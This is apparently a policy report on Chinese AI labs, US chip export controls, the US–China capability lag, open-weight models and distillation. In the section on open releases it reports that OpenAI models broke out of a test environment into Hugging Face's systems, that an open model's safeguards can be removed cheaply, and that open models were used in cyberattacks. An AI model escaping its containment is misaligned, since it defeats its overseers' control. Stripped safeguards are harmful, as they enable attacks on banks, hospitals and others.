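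V3 also departed less from the trend than the reaction suggested. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 some 21 months earlier. Matching GPT-4 with that much less compute would require training methods to become 2.8 times as efficient each year, near the bottom of the industry's range of 2.5 to 6 times. V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, so the true gain was larger, but it may still have been within that range.

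### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

By 2026 Chinese labs were training much larger models. The table gives estimates of the compute used in each main training run, calculated as six operations per active parameter per token. The estimates exclude reinforcement learning.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
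| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2 × 10^25 |

V4 Pro's main improvements reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer. One merges every four tokens into a single entry and uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens into a single entry and uses all the entries. With one million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much attention memory. This helps most with reasoning and long autonomous tasks, where the model has to process a lot of text.

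DeepSeek also stored V4's experts as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic on existing chips. A new program that overlaps computation with communication made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast and reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek tested the program on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which is evidence that Huawei chips can run V4, but not that DeepSeek trained it on them.

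The smaller V4 Flash beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests with 13 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, so each answer takes far less arithmetic. But DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, only about a quarter fewer than for V3. The savings therefore help a company that has to serve many users much more than one that wants to train a bigger model.

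Kimi K3 relied more on size. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the model uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot also redesigned attention to use less memory and let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that these changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2. K2 came out a year earlier, so by Moonshot's own figure its methods improved at an ordinary pace.

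Extra compute probably contributed more to K3 than efficiency gains did. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters for K2, so K3 uses 3.25 times as many operations per token. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on no more text than K2, training compute grew by more than efficiency did. If Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, training compute grew about sevenfold.

Moonshot's source for that compute is disputed. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, which contain Nvidia's B300 chips, and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Tom's Hardware notes that Moonshot's published tests of chip software involved Nvidia's H200 and a chip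 from an unnamed supplier, but these tests don't settle the dispute, because a company can test software on one chip and train on another. If Kratsios is right, K3 is better evidence of how far the controls were evaded than of what a lab can do with restricted hardware.

K3 is also expensive to run. Its parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, about the combined memory of ten H200s, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 chips. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, more than four times the price of V4 Pro. R1 alarmed investors partly because it was cheap, but Moonshot didn't price K3 as a cheaper substitute for American models.

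These training runs are small next to China's total stock of chips, which is perhaps 2.7 million H100-equivalents. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, training V4 Pro would take about 8 million H800 hours. On 20,000 chips, that is 16 days, and K3 would take about five weeks. A shortage that prevents larger runs must therefore come from how the chips are divided among companies, and from what each company also needs for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

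### How many months behind

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models against American ones. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

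CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model with a similar θ. The closest match for V4 Pro was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI's newest model then, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

DeepSeek estimates the gap at three to six months. On the tests it chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI got similar results on well-known public tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics competition and 74% on a popular programming test, compared with 100% and 81% for GPT-5.5. The differences were much larger on tests that developers can't easily prepare for. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate software into another programming language, V4 Pro scored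 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and when CAISI published an earlier evaluation, the commerce secretary declared that American AI dominates. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek had no reason to do. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate for work that differs from the published tests.

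Epoch AI, using a similar statistical method, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese scores on its index hardly changed between July 2025, when an Alibaba model scored 145.3, and December, when DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6. Over the same months, the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. CAISI likewise found that Moonshot's K2 Thinking, released that November, improved only modestly on a DeepSeek model from August. The lag grows during such periods and shrinks when a strong new Chinese model appears, so an estimate made in the week of its release is close to the minimum.

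In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch AI's index, which puts the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. The same analysis puts the gap at only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 is very good.

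| Estimate | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 3–6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best model at each date since 2023 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |

How K3 compares with American models depends on the tasks tested, as it did for V4 Pro. In the 35 test results Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But none of the tests covered cybersecurity, and few involved difficult mathematics. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing institutes, found K3 well behind in cyberattacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and K3 in none. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a whole company network in one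 of ten attempts. If the aim of export controls is to deny China such capabilities, that one success may matter more than K3's average lag.

Stanford University's AI Index reports a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The percentage means little because the scores have no natural zero. With a top score near 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Many everyday questions don't require a frontier model, so voters often can't tell the two apart. The gap is a better guide to commercial competition than to China's progress on the hardest tasks.

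All of these estimates compare released models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, a model stronger than K3, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Even then, only selected organisations got access. Scaling01 extends the trend of the best Chinese models and finds that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The 11 months are a forecast of how long China needs to match the current best American model, while the 4.4 to 5.3 months measure how long ago an American model was as good as K3. The forecast is longer because the best American models have improved faster than the Chinese ones, and it is less certain, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

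### Two readings of the lag

After K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had shown it could close the gap quickly, even if American labs pulled ahead again. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind goes further and thinks the Western consensus wrongly assumes that compute determines capability. On this view, efficiency has largely cancelled out the controls. The opposite view is that the controls have kept China from catching up. A week before K3's release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier".

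The seven-month lag does not show how much the controls have slowed Chinese labs, because without them the labs might have trailed by just as much or might have caught up. Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it has no earlier data for comparison. Even earlier data would be hard to interpret, because far more Chinese companies build large models now than in 2021.

Several comparisons suggest that chips aren't the whole explanation for China's lag. By Epoch AI's estimates, Elon Musk's company xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3. In spring 2025 the two models scored 138.7 and 136.5, with overlapping margins of error. Mistral, a French developer that can buy any chip it can afford, released a model in May 2025 that scored well below one Alibaba had released days earlier. Some of China's lag could therefore exist without export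 controls, because building the best model takes money and experience that few companies have.

V4 Pro is the best evidence that DeepSeek is unusually efficient. CAISI rates it about as capable as GPT-5. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly seven times as many as V4 Pro's main training run. Eight months of general progress would explain a factor of about two to three of that difference. The remaining factor of two to four could come from DeepSeek's skill, from distillation of American models, from the reinforcement learning that the V4 estimate leaves out, or from a mistake in the GPT-5 estimate. DeepSeek has also become more competitive on cost. In September 2025 CAISI found an American model that did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best, but by May 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests.

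The lag, however, is about as long as the shortage of chips would predict. With a sevenfold compute gap, methods that improve threefold a year and compute that grows fivefold a year, the catch-up formula gives a lag of just under nine months. The numbers in the formula are too uncertain for the match to prove much, and copying a competitor takes time on any hardware. But if the formula is roughly right, ordinary progress explains the lag, and China could come closer with more chips. Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so even the model that alarmed Washington was not a sudden change of pace.

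The controls have probably lengthened the lag by some months, and efficiency gains have kept it from growing further. It is impossible to tell from the lag alone how many months the controls added. The lag so far also reflects leaky controls, so it doesn't show how well watertight ones would work.

### What developers say about their chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Two years later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing K3. According to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, the company wrote, "Our GPUs are feeling it." Many users also found K3 slower than the leading American models. The episode doesn't prove that the controls were responsible, because a company has reason to advertise that demand exceeds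 its capacity, and OpenAI also paused subscriptions in 2023. But Moonshot is unlikely to have turned away paying customers if it had chips to spare.

Chinese labs have far fewer resources than their American competitors. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a visitor to Moonshot recalls shocking its researchers by joking that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s. According to the same essay, people in China started using AI later than Americans did, so Chinese labs can devote a larger share of their chips to training. K3's popularity weakens that advantage because serving new customers takes chips that could have trained the next model.

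People familiar with Moonshot's plans said in November that the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all the computing it rents overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai has already missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on better American safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could delay the release to early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released a model with 750 billion parameters, which it says performs as well as models three to four times as large.

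These sources are anonymous, and a Chinese company that wants the rule softened might exaggerate the harm. But a lab that depends on foreign investors and customers also has reason to hide such a weakness. Moonshot's forecast is the closest thing to a direct estimate of how much rented chips help a Chinese developer.

### What should happen after the November 2026 rule

If efficiency gains have fully offset the controls, losing access to rented chips should make little difference. Moonshot would keep roughly to its six-month schedule, and new Chinese flagship models would still arrive four to eight months behind the leading American models.

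If chips are what holds China back, the lag should grow. Rented chips may be three-eighths of Chinese compute, so losing them all would widen a sevenfold gap to about elevenfold. At the same growth rates as before, the catch-up time would rise from just under nine months to just under eleven. If Chinese compute only doubled each year after that loss, the catch-up time would be about 16 months, and the lag would keep growing as long as American compute grew faster.

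Slower releases would lengthen the lag in another way, even if each new Moonshot model came as close to the frontier as the last. The company falls a month further behind every month between releases, so releasing every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to its average lag and six to its maximum. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because another lab may release a strong model in the meantime.

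Forecasts so far lean towards a longer lag. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. Xiang Ligang, quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), says the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive, though he expects China to do as well as the United States in affordable, practical AI. A nine-month lag would not show which of the two readings is right, because it is well within the range of the past three years.

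A change of two months is also smaller than the differences between estimates from different methods. To detect it, CAISI or Epoch AI would have to apply the same tests to several Chinese models in a row. The relevant models are those due from mid-2027, because labs will have trained most earlier ones before the February deadline for licences.

The crackdown on distillation complicates the test, because it began to slow Chinese labs at about the same time. Comparing labs that trained mainly on rented chips with labs that trained mainly in China could separate the two causes. Both groups face the same safeguards against distillation, so if only the first slows down after February, the loss of chips is the more likely reason.

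## Open-weight models and distillation

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but the finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone can copy once its developer publishes it. A country that can't buy the chips can therefore still get a model trained on them. A Chinese developer can start from a published American model and skip most of the training. People elsewhere can use a Chinese model instead of an American one, and labs can copy the methods they find in published models and papers. If a model's weights are secret, a developer can still copy some of its capability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

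### Building on American models

Developers adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little more on new examples. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V3's. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on 5 billion tokens takes one three-thousandth as many operations. Sixteen A100s, the Nvidia chips that the US restricted in 2022, could do it in about two weeks.

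DeepSeek has used this shortcut itself, making smaller versions of R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on R1's answers. These versions are much cheaper to run, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had also adapted an older Llama model for a chatbot called ChatBIT.

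American open models are now less useful to Chinese labs because Chinese open models are better. OpenAI's main open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's capability index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, so a leading Chinese lab would gain little by starting from the American model. Western labs now use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

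### Chinese models in use abroad

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Luong reports that developers there had made more than 100,000 derivatives of them by March 2026. Sequoia Capital, citing the ATOM project's report, says Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Counting derivatives exaggerates Qwen's importance somewhat, because a derivative that nobody uses counts as much as one used by millions. Download counts have a similar problem, since an automated system may download the same file many times.

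The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party have collected better evidence of actual use by examining three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that adapted Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each.

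Price is one reason. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index, but Luong puts their average prices at $1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens, respectively. The chairmen add that the models are easy to customise, and that American developers offer no open alternative that matches them on both price and performance.

Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States. The customer therefore supplies the chips, and Alibaba reaches users it might not have enough chips to serve itself. This is probably the main way open release helps a Chinese lab get around a chip shortage. However, the lab may earn nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese model developer, so their use of the models gives Chinese labs no money for more chips.

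The chairmen fear that free models will create dependence and that Chinese companies will later start charging. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and later took years to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which is a substantial effort but much less than rebuilding a phone network. A company also keeps its copy of a model whatever Beijing does, though it may lose access to future versions.

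Adoption of Chinese models abroad does little to offset the controls' effect inside China. It does more to weaken the advantage Washington hopes to get from leading in AI, because customers who switch to Qwen no longer help pay for American research and chips.

### How published methods spread

Other labs also learn how to build models from open releases. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large mixture-of-experts models and step-by-step reasoning among open developers, although it invented neither. Moonshot's Kimi K2 then used an architecture much like DeepSeek V3's, so Moonshot didn't have to test every design choice again.

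This kind of sharing is especially useful when chips are scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five Chinese labs can each run 100 experiments a year and an American lab can run 700. If everyone keeps their results secret, the American lab has seven times as many results as each Chinese lab. If the Chinese labs publish everything, each has the results of 500 experiments. The American lab can read those too, which gives it 1,200, but that is only 2.4 times as many as each Chinese lab has. Real labs often run the same experiments and don't publish everything, so the true effect is smaller.

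Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, ask whether the controls pushed China towards openness. They studied forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to work on separately, on the code-sharing website GitHub. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The gap between the two groups was widest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

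The result fits the idea that restrictions make freely available models more attractive, but it doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the rise. Several of the events fell close to important model releases. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek published V3 in the same month as the December 2024 controls. Chinese developers may have responded to the releases instead. American developers are also an imperfect comparison group, because their use of open models levelled off earlier while Chinese use kept growing, so a gap would have opened around almost any date. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that China's government was already promoting open source before the controls, and they describe their result as an association.

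A better test would add developers in countries the controls don't affect, such as France or India, and leave out weeks with major releases. If forks by Chinese developers still jumped after each new control and forks by the others didn't, there would be much stronger evidence that the controls caused the jumps.

Jin and colleagues also find that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards fine-tuning with few resources, model compression and cheaper inference. This shift is easier to connect to the chip shortage, because these methods save computing power, which the controls made scarce. Some of the savings come from foreign software. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is free for Chinese companies to use and lets the same chips serve two to four times as many requests.

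### How distillation works

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions and a developer trains a weaker "student" on the answers. The original method used the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces, so they get less information from each answer, but they can collect a great many answers.

In a 2024 distillation project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The project appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Reuters found that distillation had since spread from academic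 experiments to ordinary industrial use.

Distillation saves the most compute on problems that the student model can rarely solve. Suppose a Chinese model solves a hard programming task once in 50 attempts and an American model solves it once in two. To collect one correct solution, the Chinese lab needs on average either 50 attempts on its own chips or two queries to the American model, which run on the American company's chips. Distillation is similar to remote access in this way, except that the Chinese lab gets finished answers instead of computing time.

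Distillation has limits. A model's answers don't reveal its architecture, its training code or the software that coordinates thousands of chips, so DeepSeek could not have learned its attention compression from ChatGPT's replies. The student model also needs to be good already, which still takes a large training run. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

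### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers from its models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House then warned in April of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

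In a joint cybersecurity advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from American models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies describe intermediaries called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from, and teams that share premium subscriptions. They also allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In their view, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

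China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes it as saying that the accusations were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai calls the dispute a new round of technology controls.

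Distillation is common and generally legal, as the ministry says, but the American complaint is mainly about access. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts to evade those restrictions. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no commitments, a US official told Reuters.

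### How much distillation explains

The same official said Washington thinks large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each has some reason to favour the answer they gave.

Distillation seems to have played a limited role, since it can't have supplied more than a small part of Chinese labs' training text. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 460 times as many. Even the agencies count the tokens taken from American models in billions, while Chinese labs do their main training runs on trillions.

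That small part may still be very valuable. Developers use such examples late in training to teach a model to reason, write software and work as an agent, and a few billion good tokens can make a large difference at that stage. Answers from American models probably saved Chinese labs a good deal of reinforcement learning and some months of work in these areas, but they don't explain why the underlying models are strong or cheap to run.

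The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. Those models could have contributed to later updates, but not to the releases that alarmed investors in January 2025. The agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish, but their published evidence doesn't show that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's early success. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much Chinese progress came from distillation.

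A lab could measure how much distillation from an American model helps by training two copies of the same open base model with the same number of chips. One copy would learn from the American model's answers, and the other only from its own attempts. The difference in their scores would show how much the answers helped. The lab could then keep training the second copy until it caught up, and the extra compute needed would show how much compute the answers had replaced.

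Distillation could matter more for specialised military tools, which don't need to match the best general models. In July, Reuters reported in an article on MyJoyOnline that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army widely use answers from American models to train small systems that run locally. Chip controls can do little to prevent the development of such small systems.

### Running a model still takes chips

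A published model is free to download but not to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so its file size is

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model's 1,400 gigabytes of parameters takes ten chips. Working memory has to hold the text of every conversation in progress, and only 10 gigabytes would be left for it across all ten chips, so a useful system needs considerably more.

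Serving many people takes far more chips. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, with about two operations for each, so generating a token takes about 208 billion operations. At its peak 8-bit speed, an H200 could produce about 9,500 tokens a second, but memory usually keeps chips well below their peak. If H200s ran at a tenth of that speed and 100 million people each used 20,000 tokens a day, the service would need about 24,000 H200s on average, and perhaps twice as many at busy times. Only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by early November.

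China as a whole could spare that many chips for a chatbot, but agents that work for hours on a task would need more. If each person's agent used 2 million tokens a day, the same 100 million people would need about 2.4 million H200s, more than the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may have in China. The usage figures are invented, but the calculation shows that chip supply still limits how widely China can deploy the best models, even when their weights are open.

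Smaller models get around part of this limit. A model with 31 billion parameters takes up 15.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a good consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models of this kind match frontier performance within a year or less. Luong argues that China can therefore spread AI through its factories and collect valuable industrial data without the newest chips. This argument is convincing for tasks that a year-old level of ability can handle. But the Chinese companies could also supply these models privately, so China doesn't depend on open release for this advantage.

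### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are mostly Chinese, so their lag behind the closed frontier overlaps with the US-China lag, but the two differ. The open-model lag measures how long a new capability stays under its developer's control. The table shows recent estimates, including several from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

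| Source and date | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

A four-month lag can be a bigger gap than it sounds. Epoch AI equates it with 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The cyber estimates use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the lag is growing again.

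The lag may be longer in cyber because American companies train their models to refuse many hacking requests, and a Chinese lab can't easily distil answers that the teacher model doesn't provide. This is speculation, and Chinese labs may instead have worked on cyber skills later than on programming.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026). Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it has had to build its recent models without licensed access to American chips. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five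 months earlier. The Commerce Department's CAISI judged the predecessor, GLM-5.2, to be probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

### Signs that Chinese labs are closing up

Chinese labs don't publish the weights of all their models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service. Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, and published the weights later. The House chairmen report that some new model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

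So far this hasn't taken the best Chinese models away from the public. Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, below the open Kimi K2.6. But labs that lose money on free models have a good reason to start charging, and if they do, the chip controls will constrain them more. Users can't run a closed model on their own servers, so the lab has to supply all the chips. A Chinese company that wanted to sell its best model worldwide as a closed model would need far more compute than one that gives it away.

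### Export law on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first US export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted every model whose weights were public. BIS had concluded that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so whenever a better open model came out, more closed models would have become exempt.

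Even without the exemption, the models discussed here would have fallen below the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and K3's main training run took perhaps 2 × 10^25. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, so the restriction on weights had no practical effect.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, say the order was ostensibly a response to fears about hacking. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning.

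The shutdown was temporary. Commerce authorised release to some trusted partners the same month, and Anthropic's Fable models are on general sale in December 2026. Their return doesn't by itself show whether Commerce cancelled the order or licensed the sales. This matters to foreign customers because, if the order is still in force, Commerce could tighten the terms again without writing a new rule.

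The episode made open models look more reliable to governments outside the United States and China. Washington could stop people from using Claude because the model runs on servers Anthropic controls, but nobody can cut off a copy of Qwen in a Brazilian data centre this way. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to keep open-weight models as a hedge, although they warn that this choice is politically risky. Donald Trump threatened in July to block American access to Chinese models, according to the German broadcaster DW.

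### Whether to restrict open releases

The best reason to restrict open releases is that nobody can reverse them. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these options once the weights are public. The House chairmen estimate that removing a published model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute. They also cite reports that someone breached several South Korean banks in the autumn with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

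Open-weight models also make cyberattacks cheap. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheaper models didn't always get as far, but an attacker can afford many attempts.

Defenders benefit from open models as well. Organisations can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies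 that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as attackers do.

American restrictions on open releases look like a weak way to slow China. Washington can stop Meta or OpenAI from publishing a model, but not Chinese labs such as Moonshot. As long as Chinese open models are better than American ones, a US ban would take little from Chinese labs and leave foreign users with even fewer American alternatives. Even the House chairmen, who are concerned about China, want the United States to build more open models. A ban might also face a constitutional challenge. A US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, though it is unclear whether this extends to model weights, which humans can't read.

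Restricting the release of an American model's weights would be much easier to justify if the model were well ahead of every open Chinese one. Publishing them would give Chinese labs the result of a training run that they might lack the chips to repeat for another year. The danger would also depend on the model's capabilities. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, and the same test makes sense for American releases.

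Researchers could check some of the disputed facts. To see whether American open-weight releases still help China, they could compare the weights of leading Chinese and American models, because a fine-tuned model usually keeps recognisable traces of the model it was built from. If few recent Chinese models are built on American ones, an American ban on open-weight releases would do little to slow China. Investigators could also record which model attackers used in each serious incident and test whether an older open model would have been enough. If so, restricting the newest release wouldn't have prevented the attack.

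The value of the months before an open model catches up also depends on whether defenders can use them. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. If most organisations take longer than six months to close known holes, a six-month delay in open release would protect them very little. Surveys of how quickly hospitals, banks and utilities install updates would show how much the delay protects them.

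## Who pays for China's chips and data centres

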